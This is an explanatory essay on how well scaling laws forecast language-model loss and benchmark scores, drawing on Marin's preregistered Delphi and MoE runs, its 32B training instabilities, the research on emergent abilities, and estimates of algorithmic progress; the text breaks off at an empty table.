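Marin, a project that develops language models in public, made the forecast that outsiders can check best. Will Held and the Marin community described it in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026). For their Delphi suite, they wrote a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, trained a set of models with it, and fitted a scaling law to the smaller ones. Marin preregistered the forecast, recording it before the result existed, and reports that it predicted the largest run's final loss within 0.2%.

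*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes a fit to 81 small training runs, which used between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The fit excluded seven larger runs: three at $10^{21}$ FLOP with different random seeds, three at $10^{22}$, and one at $10^{23}$, which is 333 times the largest budget in the fit. Marin's *About Delphi* lists the $10^{23}$ run at 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens.

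The recipe avoids several of the faults that distorted Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. Every model uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and trains on the same mixture of three public datasets. Warm-up takes the first 10% of each run, so small models don't spend most of their training in it. The learning rate then stays constant before falling to zero over the last 20%. The optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value. This replaces weight decay, which normally keeps weights from growing, and leaves one less setting to tune.

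The learning rate still has to change with scale. One part of Delphi's rule multiplies it by

$$\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^{0.3}$$

where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. The factor is 0.74 for a run of 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the largest run. The 0.3 is itself an extrapolated constant. If the right value had been 0.4, the largest run's learning rate would have been about 1.7 times too high, and nothing in the loss formula would have warned of it.

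### What an error of 0.2% means in compute

Marin's 0.2% is a share of the total loss, which includes the floor. To convert a relative error $\epsilon$ in a loss $L$ into compute, express it as a share of the excess loss and raise the result to the power $1/\gamma$:

$$\text{error in compute} = \left(1 + \frac{\epsilon L}{L - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Assume a final loss of 2.25, close to what Marin forecast for a different run with the same compute, together with the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 and exponent of 0.154. The error is then 0.0045, or 0.8% of an excess loss of 0.56. Raising 1.008 to the power 6.5 gives 1.05, so the forecast was off by about 5% in compute. Other assumptions give somewhat different answers:

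| Assumed floor | Error as a share of excess loss | Compute error, exponent 0.154 | Compute error, exponent 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.6% | 4% | 6% |
| 1.69 | 0.8% | 5% | 8% |
| 1.90 | 1.3% | 9% | 14% |

Even the worst of these is an excellent result for a 333-fold extrapolation, but it may overstate the method's accuracy. Li and Liu report that the Delphi team's forecasts missed by 0.0182 on average over all seven held-out runs. If that average and Marin's 0.2% refer to the same loss, the forecasts for the six smaller runs missed by about 0.02 on average, over four times the error for the largest run, although the smaller runs were closer to the fitted data. With the Chinchilla constants and a loss of 2.4, an error of 0.02 is equivalent to a change of about 20% in compute.

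Errors usually grow with the distance extrapolated, so the near-exact forecast at $10^{23}$ FLOP was probably partly luck. Li and Liu's own predictor used TabPFN, a model pretrained to fill in missing values in tables, to correct a Chinchilla fit to the small runs. Its errors grew as expected, from 0.005 to 0.006 to 0.032 at the three held-out budgets. Its average error, 0.0093, was about half the Delphi team's, but Li and Liu made these predictions after the runs had finished.

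### How one forecast can succeed when the data allow many

Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits to small runs, including Delphi's, could be 14-fold or more apart in compute. Marin's success is consistent with this. The range includes every set of constants that fits the losses well enough, and the one forecast Marin committed to can be right even if the losses would have allowed others.

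Luck alone is unlikely to explain the accuracy of Marin's forecast. A forecast drawn at random from a 14-fold range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, would come within 5% of the truth about 4% of the time and within 20% about 14% of the time. Either most of the good fits give forecasts near the truth, or Marin's choice of formula and fitting procedure added information that the losses alone do not contain.

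There is some evidence that this choice matters in practice. When Li and Liu fitted the Chinchilla formula to the 81 small runs, its forecasts for the seven large ones missed by 0.149 on average, eight times the Delphi team's error. Under the same assumptions as before, that corresponds to more than a threefold error in compute.

The forecasts also depend on the small runs that use the most compute. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies the approach to midtraining, a later stage in which a model trains on more selective data. It predicts losses at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP and lets readers choose which small runs to include in the fit. The predictions get worse without the runs at $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and the fit fails if the cutoff drops much further.

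### Marin's mixture-of-experts runs

In spring 2026, Marin preregistered a loss forecast of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token, and a budget of $10^{23}$ FLOP.

Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which relays an announcement by Percy Liang of Marin, reports that the run reached a lower loss than forecast. This is good news about the model, but it is still a forecast error. Backlist does not give the final loss, which matters because, with the Chinchilla floor and exponent, each 0.01 of loss at this level corresponds to about 12% in compute.

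Marin's next forecast has been less accurate so far. It is for a mixture-of-experts model with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Marin fitted a law to four smaller runs, fixing the loss floor at 1.5 and fitting each stage of training separately. On 25 August 2026, when the large run was about 4% complete, Li and Liu archived this law and their own forecast. They then compared both with the next 14 measurements, up to 14.6% of the way through training.

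Forecasts from Marin's law were off by 0.0576 on average. For a loss of 2.25, this is an error of 2.6%, about 13 times Delphi's headline error. Assuming the law's own floor of 1.5 and the Chinchilla exponent, changing compute by a factor of about 1.6 would change the loss by the same amount. These losses are from early in training, so the error in the final loss could be smaller or larger. On 24 September the run was marked as crashed in the public log, and the forecasts of its final loss were still untested.

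Li and Liu's forecast had an average error of 0.0216, but it used the first five measurements from the large run itself. Without them, the same method had an error of 0.0788, larger than that of Marin's law. Early measurements also helped on Delphi, where TabPFN predicted the rest of each held-out run with 56% less error on average after seeing the first fifth, although predictions improved for only four of the seven runs. A developer can use such updates to decide whether to continue a run, but only after paying for the first fifth.

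### What the successful forecasts held fixed

All of these forecasts predict the loss a given recipe will reach with more compute, and the training data are an important part of that recipe. Li and Liu used DataDecide, a public collection of runs that combines 25 data recipes with 14 model sizes, to measure how much the data matter. They predicted the losses of the two largest sizes, 750 million and 1 billion parameters, from those of the smaller ones. The average error was 0.018 when the inputs included the data recipe and 0.112 when they did not.

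Model size explained nearly all of the variation across the whole collection, because the sizes differed so much. Among models of the same size, the data recipe explained 99% of the variation. A developer who improves the dataset after finishing the small runs therefore needs to redo them. The old curve may still have about the right slope, but an unmeasured shift of 0.1 in loss would be several times larger than the Delphi team's average error.

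The forecasts also assume good training settings. Lourie and colleagues compared a scaling law for the loss at the best settings with several models that predict the loss at any settings, including bad ones. These models predicted the loss better when they took the settings into account than when they used only parameters and tokens, but none was as accurate as the scaling law was for the best settings. If a developer tunes the large run less thoroughly than the small ones, which is likely when the large model can be trained only once, the scaling law will predict too low a loss.

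Switching to another measure of loss can also make a forecast less accurate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeated part of Delphi's method using the loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, measured in bits per byte. The law relating compute to this loss became inaccurate when the test held out enough of the larger models. The loss also followed a much less regular trend in model families trained further after pretraining. Delphi's success on broad text doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on narrow text, even with the same models.

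### What no loss curve predicted in Marin's 32B run

A scaling-law forecast also assumes that the run will finish without serious problems. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model shows how that assumption can fail. Marin scaled up a recipe that had worked for an 8-billion-parameter model. For about 70,000 steps, training went roughly as expected, except that the loss spiked more often than it had in the smaller model. The loss usually recovered quickly, and several outside researchers told the team that the spikes looked acceptable.

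The team tried to suppress the spikes. The optimizer uses gradients to update the parameters, and spikes tended to follow unusually large ones, so at about 56,000 steps the team lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. At about 72,000 steps it began to shrink any update much larger than the recent average, and it also tried skipping such updates. These measures may have softened the spikes but didn't stop them. By 80,000 steps, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the run could not continue as it was.

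Rebuilding the optimizer's internal records from the last good checkpoint helped for a few thousand steps, but then the loss spikes came back. Switching to another optimizer, Muon, also failed. The spikes stopped after the team added QK-Norm to the architecture and resumed training with the existing weights. QK-Norm normalizes two sets of numbers that the model compares to determine which earlier tokens to attend to. After the change, the loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

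More small runs of the same kind might not have given a warning. The 8-billion-parameter model had been stable without QK-Norm, and so had a trial run of a 70-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of the one that failed. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so other settings might have avoided the problem. Instability apparently depends on the combination of size, settings and length of training, and the final losses of small runs that finished normally are little help in predicting it.

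All of Delphi's models already include the remedy, QK-Norm. But the success of its largest run is no evidence that training would be stable at the scale where the 32B run failed. By the $6ND$ rule, the 32B model had used about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP when the team changed its architecture, five times as much as Delphi's largest run.

Two more problems appeared in the final stage, when the learning rate falls. The training data accidentally included test questions from a mathematics benchmark, and the shuffling method had left related texts close together. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted abruptly while the loss on held-out text stayed the same. The team went back to step 160,000, changed the mathematics data and the shuffling method, and repeated the stage. With the new data order, all the held-out losses improved.

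The stage that Marin discarded had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, and the finished model's training used 6.44 trillion, so repeating the stage added about 17% to the compute. This is more than the compute error implied by Delphi's 0.2% forecast error under any assumption in the table. A developer budgeting for a large run needs to allow for such repeats, and cannot estimate that allowance from a loss curve.

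### Missing failures and preregistration

Documented failures are rare, and most of the ones in this section come from researchers who tested a forecasting method on finished public runs. It's hard to know how many failed forecasts developers have left unpublished. Companies have more reason to publish accurate forecasts, which make them look competent, than failed ones, which may reveal that they wasted money on a large run.

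Publishing only the successful forecasts could greatly distort the record. Suppose that 20 developers each forecast a large run, with a typical error of a factor of two in compute. By chance, about 6% of such forecasts land within 5% of the truth, so there is roughly a 70% probability that at least one of the 20 does. If only that developer publishes, readers would conclude that the method is at least ten times as accurate as it is.

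A single developer can produce the same distortion without deliberately hiding anything. After the large run, it can choose among several formulas, test sets and ways of treating outliers, and at least one reasonable-looking forecast will probably match the result. Publishing a forecast before the run prevents the developer from choosing one to fit the result.

Preregistration works best when it covers the scoring rules as well as the predicted number. Li and Liu fixed their predictions for the 535-billion-parameter run before any results arrived, but they settled the scoring rules only after the first two results had arrived. They also recorded the predictions with a timestamp in their own version-control system rather than in an independent registry.

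A preregistered range is more informative than a single number if it is narrow enough that the result could plausibly fall outside it. All 14 measurements fell inside Li and Liu's 90% intervals, but their interval for the final loss runs from 1.85 to 2.46. Assuming an irreducible loss of 1.5, the excess loss at the top of that interval is 2.7 times the excess at the bottom, which corresponds to a several-hundred-fold difference in compute at the Chinchilla exponent. An interval that wide is likely to contain the result but is of little help in planning.

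Standard statistical intervals tend to be too narrow. In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that 95% intervals from ordinary least squares contained the losses at all the larger scales at once only 61% of the time. This is a strict test, since five independent intervals that were each right 95% of the time would all be right only 77% of the time, but 61% is still well below that.

Preregistration also needs a rule for runs that change or stop. If someone had preregistered a final loss for Marin's 32B model under its original architecture, the switch to QK-Norm would have left that forecast untested. Dropping these runs leaves only those that went smoothly, which a scaling law describes best. Marin's open logs reduce this problem. They record the settings, code versions, data and results at every stage, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), so outsiders can count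 the restarts and abandoned attempts as well as the finished models.

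## From predicted loss to predicted performance on tasks

Marin predicted its largest Delphi run's loss to within 0.2%, but a loss prediction alone is not enough to predict whether the model can write a working program or answer a chemistry question. Tests of such abilities are called *downstream tasks*. To forecast a score on one, a developer also needs to know how the score depends on loss, which is usually harder to measure than the scaling law itself.

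### The two stages

The usual method has two stages:

1. Fit a scaling law to small runs and predict the loss at the planned compute. Developers often use the loss on the task's own correct answers instead of the loss on general text.
2. Plot accuracy against loss for models that already exist, fit a curve, and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

The second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores start near chance and level off at a ceiling. With $Q$ for accuracy,

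$$Q(L) = Q_0 + \frac{Q_1 - Q_0}{1 + e^{s(L - L_{mid})}}$$

$Q_0$ is the chance score, $Q_1$ is the ceiling, $L_{mid}$ is the loss at which a model has made half of the possible gain, and $s$ sets the steepness. If $p$ is the share of the gain already made, a small error $\epsilon$ in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about

$$s\,(Q_1 - Q_0)\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 in the middle of the curve and only about 0.01 when a model has made 1% or 99% of the gain. Take an invented test with four answer choices, so that chance is 25%, and let the ceiling be 100%, $L_{mid} = 2.0$ and $s = 15$. A predicted loss that is 0.05 too low has these effects:

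| True loss | True score | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 25.8% | 26.7% | 0.9 points |
| 2.15 | 32.2% | 38.7% | 6.5 points |
| 2.00 | 62.5% | 75.9% | 13.4 points |
| 1.85 | 92.8% | 96.4% | 3.6 points |
| 1.70 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.4 points |

On the steepest part of this curve, Marin's headline error of about 0.0045 in loss would shift the score by 1.3 points, and the Delphi team's average error of 0.0182 would shift it by about 5 points.

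The errors at the top of the table are small because the score has hardly started to change there. This makes them less reassuring to a developer who wants to know when the score will change. With the Chinchilla constants, reducing the loss from 2.00 to the predicted 1.95 takes about three times the compute.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions the second stage adds: that the average loss on held-out text is enough to predict the score on every task, and that the relation is a logistic curve like the one above.

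Good evidence supports the first assumption as long as the training recipe stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size.

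The relation between loss and task performance is much weaker across models trained with different recipes. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text and compared that ranking with their scores on six hard tests. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

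### Early forecasts of task scores

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-stage method to predict the largest Llama 3 model's performance on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. For the first stage, Meta's researchers fitted a line to the loss on the correct answers in runs of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP and extended it to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, an extrapolation ratio of 3,800. The method slightly underestimated the model's performance.

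This is a good result, but the test was easy in two ways. First, the researchers fitted the second stage's S-curve partly to older Llama 2 models, which were stronger and had used more compute than the small runs, so only the first stage had to extrapolate the whole distance. The older models also had different training data and split text into tokens differently, which could have spoiled the fit but apparently didn't. Second, GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on the same questions the year before. If Llama 3 was also near the ceiling, even a sizeable error in the predicted loss would have changed the predicted score very little.

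OpenAI forecast a coding score for GPT-4 without going through loss. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the researchers used HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python function, and fitted

$$-\,\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They registered the forecast internally before training ended. It was very accurate for the group of problems shown in the report, the third easiest of six. Forecasts for the other groups did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short on the easiest problems.

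OpenAI's forecast left out the 15 hardest coding problems, and the law applies only to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast also averages the logarithms of the pass rates, which gives a different result from the usual score. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%.

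OpenAI also reported a case where extrapolation would have got the direction wrong. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A later back-test in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found a shorter useful range for pass rates. It predicted the result of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from models in the same series trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

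*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen of Epoch AI, pooled many developers' models, covering 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude in compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its parameter count and number of training tokens, fitted an S-curve relating loss to score on the weaker models, and used it to predict the stronger models' scores. For average scores on two large collections of tests, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, the typical error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating tenfold in compute, and larger for longer extrapolations.

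Individual tasks were harder to predict. Owen could predict over half of them with an error below 10%, but some errors were far larger. Average performance over many tasks rises more smoothly because different tasks have their steep improvements at different levels of compute, so an accurate forecast of the average can still be wrong about the particular task that matters.

### Whether sudden gains come from the metric

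Suppose that a task needs an answer of exactly 20 tokens, and that a model has the same chance of getting each one right once the earlier ones are right. The chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | All 20 tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

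The first column shows steady improvement, while the last shows a model going from hardly being able to do the task to being able to do it. The effect is stronger for longer answers. At 200 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives only a 13% chance of getting the whole answer right, and reaching 82% takes an accuracy of 0.999.

This arithmetic is at the center of a dispute about *emergent abilities*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) used the term for tasks on which performance stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above it, a rise that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that, for a fixed set of model outputs, the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, Quanta Magazine reported that larger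 models got steadily more of the digits right in addition problems. A score that counts only fully correct sums would show a jump instead.

They also argued that some of the claimed jumps disappear with better statistics. In the 20-token example, a model with a true success rate of 1.2% has a 31% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and a researcher could easily mistake that score for a complete lack of ability.

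If the metric explains everything, forecasting becomes much easier, because a developer can extrapolate per-token accuracy and calculate the rest. Several later papers found cases that it doesn't explain:

- The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tasks that still jump after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also objects to the numerical test for emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold, despite the obvious jump at the end.
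- Du and colleagues found four tests on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For two of them, both multiple-choice exams, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice, and the same threshold appeared.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds and tested them on longer sums. It scored each model by its largest loss on any token of the answer, which is a continuous measure, and the results still fell into separate clusters.
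- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same point.

The multiple-choice result is the hardest to explain away. The model only has to pick one option, so its errors don't multiply over a long chain of tokens, yet the curve is still flat. But the 2.2 threshold applies to one text collection and one tokenizer. It's also of limited use for forecasting new abilities, because somebody has to train a model that crosses a task's threshold to find out where it is. Once a developer knows the threshold, they can use a loss forecast to predict when a model will cross it.

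The results with different seeds suggest that the same recipe can learn a task in one run and fail to learn it in another. If so, more scale may mostly raise the chance of success, and a developer who can afford only one large run can forecast that chance but not the outcome.

Some jumps also look sudden only because researchers tested too few models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected standard test scores for 77 public models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Three combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and within each family the main combination rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Performance on tasks known for emergence followed a smooth S-curve when measured against these combinations instead of compute. The researchers could predict the upper part of the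 curve from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The metric explains part of the suddenness, sparse data explains another part, and some of it seems to be real. The jump matters to users whatever its cause, because a program with 19 of its 20 tokens correct may not run.

### Why scores near zero say little about later scores

A smooth S-curve is still hard to extrapolate from its lower end, because two tasks with the same low score can improve at very different rates. Suppose today's best model scores 0.5% on each of two tasks. The log-odds of a score $Q$, $\ln\left(Q/(1-Q)\right)$, turn an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100% into a straight line, and a score of 0.5% is −5.3 in log-odds. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds on the first task and 6 on the second, the scores will rise to 1.3% and 67%.

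The difference would not have been visible in earlier models. With a tenth of today's compute, the scores would have been about 0.2% on the first task and 0.001% on the second. On a 200-question test, both would usually be measured as zero.

Sampling error makes this worse. On a test with $n$ questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,Q(1-Q)}}$$

On a test with 200 questions, the standard error of the score's log-odds is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 1.0 at a score of 0.5%, so a model's position on the curve is about seven times less precise at the low score. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem near the score expected from guessing. At a score of 25% on 200 questions, random variation is about 3 points, which is enough to hide a real gain of 1 point.

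ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely, shows how little a near-zero score rules out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best frontier score at the March 2026 release at 0.50% in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), that model scored 62.7% on the harness that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. On another one, with context-management features designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day.)

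In between, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported 30.16%. In log-odds, the three scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of roughly 1 per month in both intervals. In hindsight, they fall on a fairly straight line, although there are only three and they come from different companies' models. A forecaster in March could not have estimated the line's slope, because the leading models all scored below 1%.

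Forecasters have mostly handled scores near zero by leaving them out. OpenAI set aside the hardest coding problems, and Epoch AI states that a forecast needs some existing progress to work from. Repeated attempts can help on tasks that a program can score, but low pass rates require many of them. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts per problem for a 95% chance of at least one success.

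Patel and colleagues instead give the model an expert's written solution and record, at every token, how well the model predicts what the expert wrote next. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps. They combine several such measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, and give some tokens more weight than others.

The combined measure ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. In another test, extrapolating accuracy during training with measures of this kind gave about half the error of existing methods over an 18-fold range of compute. The ranking result concerns only the order of the models, though, and the weights came from tests on which some models already had useful scores. For a task that no model can do, a forecaster would have to use weights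 from easier tasks and hope they still apply.

### How often task scores are predictable

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether scaling laws can predict performance on tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho) found predictable scaling in 39% of cases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues) predicted accuracy directly from compute with an average error of about 2 points.

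Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed results on 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which studied 104 models and also forecast the loss of two larger runs. That study had predicted the average error over 17 tasks. Lourie and colleagues instead checked, for each task separately, whether the score followed a simple curve in loss, one that becomes a straight line after a transformation. It did for 18 of the 46. On the rest, the score got worse with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

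They also showed that the experimental setup can change the apparent trend in task performance. On one question-answering task, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on program code instead of web text. Scores on a commonsense test followed no steady trend in the 2024 data but followed a clear one in another group's results, which used a different format and number of answer choices.

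Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained their own models with one recipe, keeping 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted a law with no loss in it:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that chance counts as zero. The 20-token task would follow exactly this law if the loss per token fell as a power of compute with no floor, because the logarithm of the success rate is −20 times the loss per token. They chose the form because it can produce an S-shaped curve with only two constants and because it fitted the data, rather than deriving it this way.

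The fit used runs of $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the test runs used up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Prediction errors ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 46 in an existing collection | 12 popular benchmarks |
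| Low scores | Included | Left out of the fit if less than 5 points above chance |
| Training data | Several datasets | One mixture of web text, code and mathematics |
| Score predicted from | Loss on held-out text | Compute |
| Test | Does the score follow a simple curve? | How large is the error on bigger runs? |
| Result | 39% of tasks do | 2.0 points on average |

Both results can therefore be right. A developer who picks a task from a long list will find a simple trend less than half the time. But if small models are already improving on the task and the recipe stays fixed, the developer can forecast quite well how a model will perform after the next few-fold increase in compute. The first paper also counts a jump as unpredictable even if it follows an S-curve, which the second paper's law allows, and it did not measure how far off a forecast would have been.

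The 6.7-fold range is much smaller than the ratios in the loss forecasts, which were 300-fold or more. An error of 2 points at 6.7 times the compute corresponds to about 7 points at 1,000 times, if the whole error comes from a wrong exponent and the law predicts a score of 50% in both cases. The law also assumes that a perfect score is possible, but many benchmarks contain mislabeled questions. Treating a ceiling of 95% as 100% would cause the same kind of error as a wrong floor in a loss law.

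Krajewski and colleagues compared their direct law with two versions of the two-stage method on the same runs. The direct law's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for the two-stage versions, even though those versions often fitted the small runs better. They think the two-stage errors were larger because the second stage magnifies errors from the first. But they fitted both stages only to the same small runs, while Meta had older, stronger models to use in fitting its S-curve. A developer with such models may lose less accuracy by predicting loss first.

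### When the recipe changes too

Most forecasts of future systems can't assume a fixed recipe. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how well compute predicts scores as methods improve. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves, released between 2022 and March 2026. They estimated a *capability boundary* rather than an average trend. The boundary is the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute, and an S-curve in the logarithm of compute fit it well.

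They then fitted the boundary to models from one period, usually three months, and checked it on models from the next. If the boundary still holds, about 2% of the new models should exceed it. On four of six tests, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the observed share was within 2 percentage points of that 2%. On hard mathematics problems, a larger share of the newer models exceeded the boundary.

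The mathematics boundary moved a long way. In a separate fit by model size and release date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, the attainable score at that size reached only 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Reading the early mathematics boundary as a limit on small models would have been badly wrong, even though the fit itself contained no error.

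These tests checked predictions across time, not across compute. Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only where their compute ranges overlapped, so a stable boundary doesn't provide evidence about models larger than any in the data. The boundary also describes the best models at each compute budget, so a developer using ordinary methods should expect to perform below it.

### Poor returns in loss, large gains on tasks

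The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws, though impressively regular, describe very poor returns. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.05, accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes $2^{20}$ times as much compute, or about a million times. By his figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

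The 20th power comes from assuming that compute can remove the whole loss. In the Chinchilla fit, the loss can't fall below 1.69, so no amount of compute would halve a loss of 3. Halving the excess loss, the part above 1.69, takes about 90 times as much compute, which means compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the improvement.

A stronger reply is that people use models to do tasks, so the gains that matter to them are in task performance. In the invented four-choice test, a 14% fall in loss, from 2.15 to 1.85, raises the score from 32% to 93%. In the 20-token task, raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the model's success rate from one in eight to four in five. Both gains come from the steep part of the S-curve, where the two-stage forecast is also least accurate.

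This reply changes how much a given fall in loss improves performance, but not how much compute that fall requires. With the Chinchilla constants, reducing loss from 2.15 to 1.85 takes nearly 1,000 times the compute, so the score rises roughly 20 points for each tenfold increase. Ord observes the same pattern directly in task scores. In OpenAI's published results for its reasoning model o1, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor.

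Whether that is a poor return depends on what the score is worth, and Ord accepts that real-world effects, including revenue, may grow much faster than the technical measures. If one wrong step ruins the result, a model that succeeds 12% of the time may be nearly worthless, while one that succeeds 82% of the time may be very valuable. Scaling laws don't include the value of a given score, so anyone who argues from loss to economic value has to estimate it separately.

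## Why the gain from better algorithms depends on the amount of compute

Most of the forecasts described so far keep the training recipe fixed and change only its scale. This is unrealistic over several years, because developers also improve their recipes as they scale up. Forecasters usually combine the two trends into *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the newer methods. If the gain is 3, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP with the new method counts as $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP with the old one.

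The multiplication works for any compute budget only if the gain is the same at all of them. Evidence suggests that the gain from some of the most important innovations in language modeling varies with the budget.

### A gain that depends only on the year

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few text collections. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which effective values replace $N$ and $D$:

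$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{p(Y-Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{q(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $p$ and $q$ are the yearly rates of progress. Since compute is proportional to $ND$, better methods multiply effective compute by $e^{p+q}$ each year. In the fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a gain of about 2.8 times per year.

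From 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

In this formula the gain depends only on the year, so a tiny model from 2023 gets the same factor of 22,000 as the largest one. Ho and colleagues warn against this reading. They never observed a gain of even 10,000 in their dataset, and they expected some innovations to help more at large scale and others less. They also tried versions of the formula with different or changing exponents. These predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred version, so they could not tell from the data whether the gain depends on scale.

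### How unequal exponents change the gain

The formula given earlier for a multiplier that depends on scale started from the new method's budget. Setting the two excess losses equal in the same way, but starting from the old method's budget $C$, gives a compute-equivalent gain of

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{k_{old}}{k_{new}}\right)^{1/\gamma_{new}} C^{\,1-\gamma_{old}/\gamma_{new}}$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on $C$. On logarithmic axes, the two excess-loss curves are then parallel lines, and the gain is the horizontal distance between them. With exponents of 0.15 and 0.16, the gain is proportional to $C^{1 - 0.15/0.16} = C^{0.0625}$, so a millionfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

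| Old exponent | New exponent | Change in gain, 1,000 times the compute | Change in gain, 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
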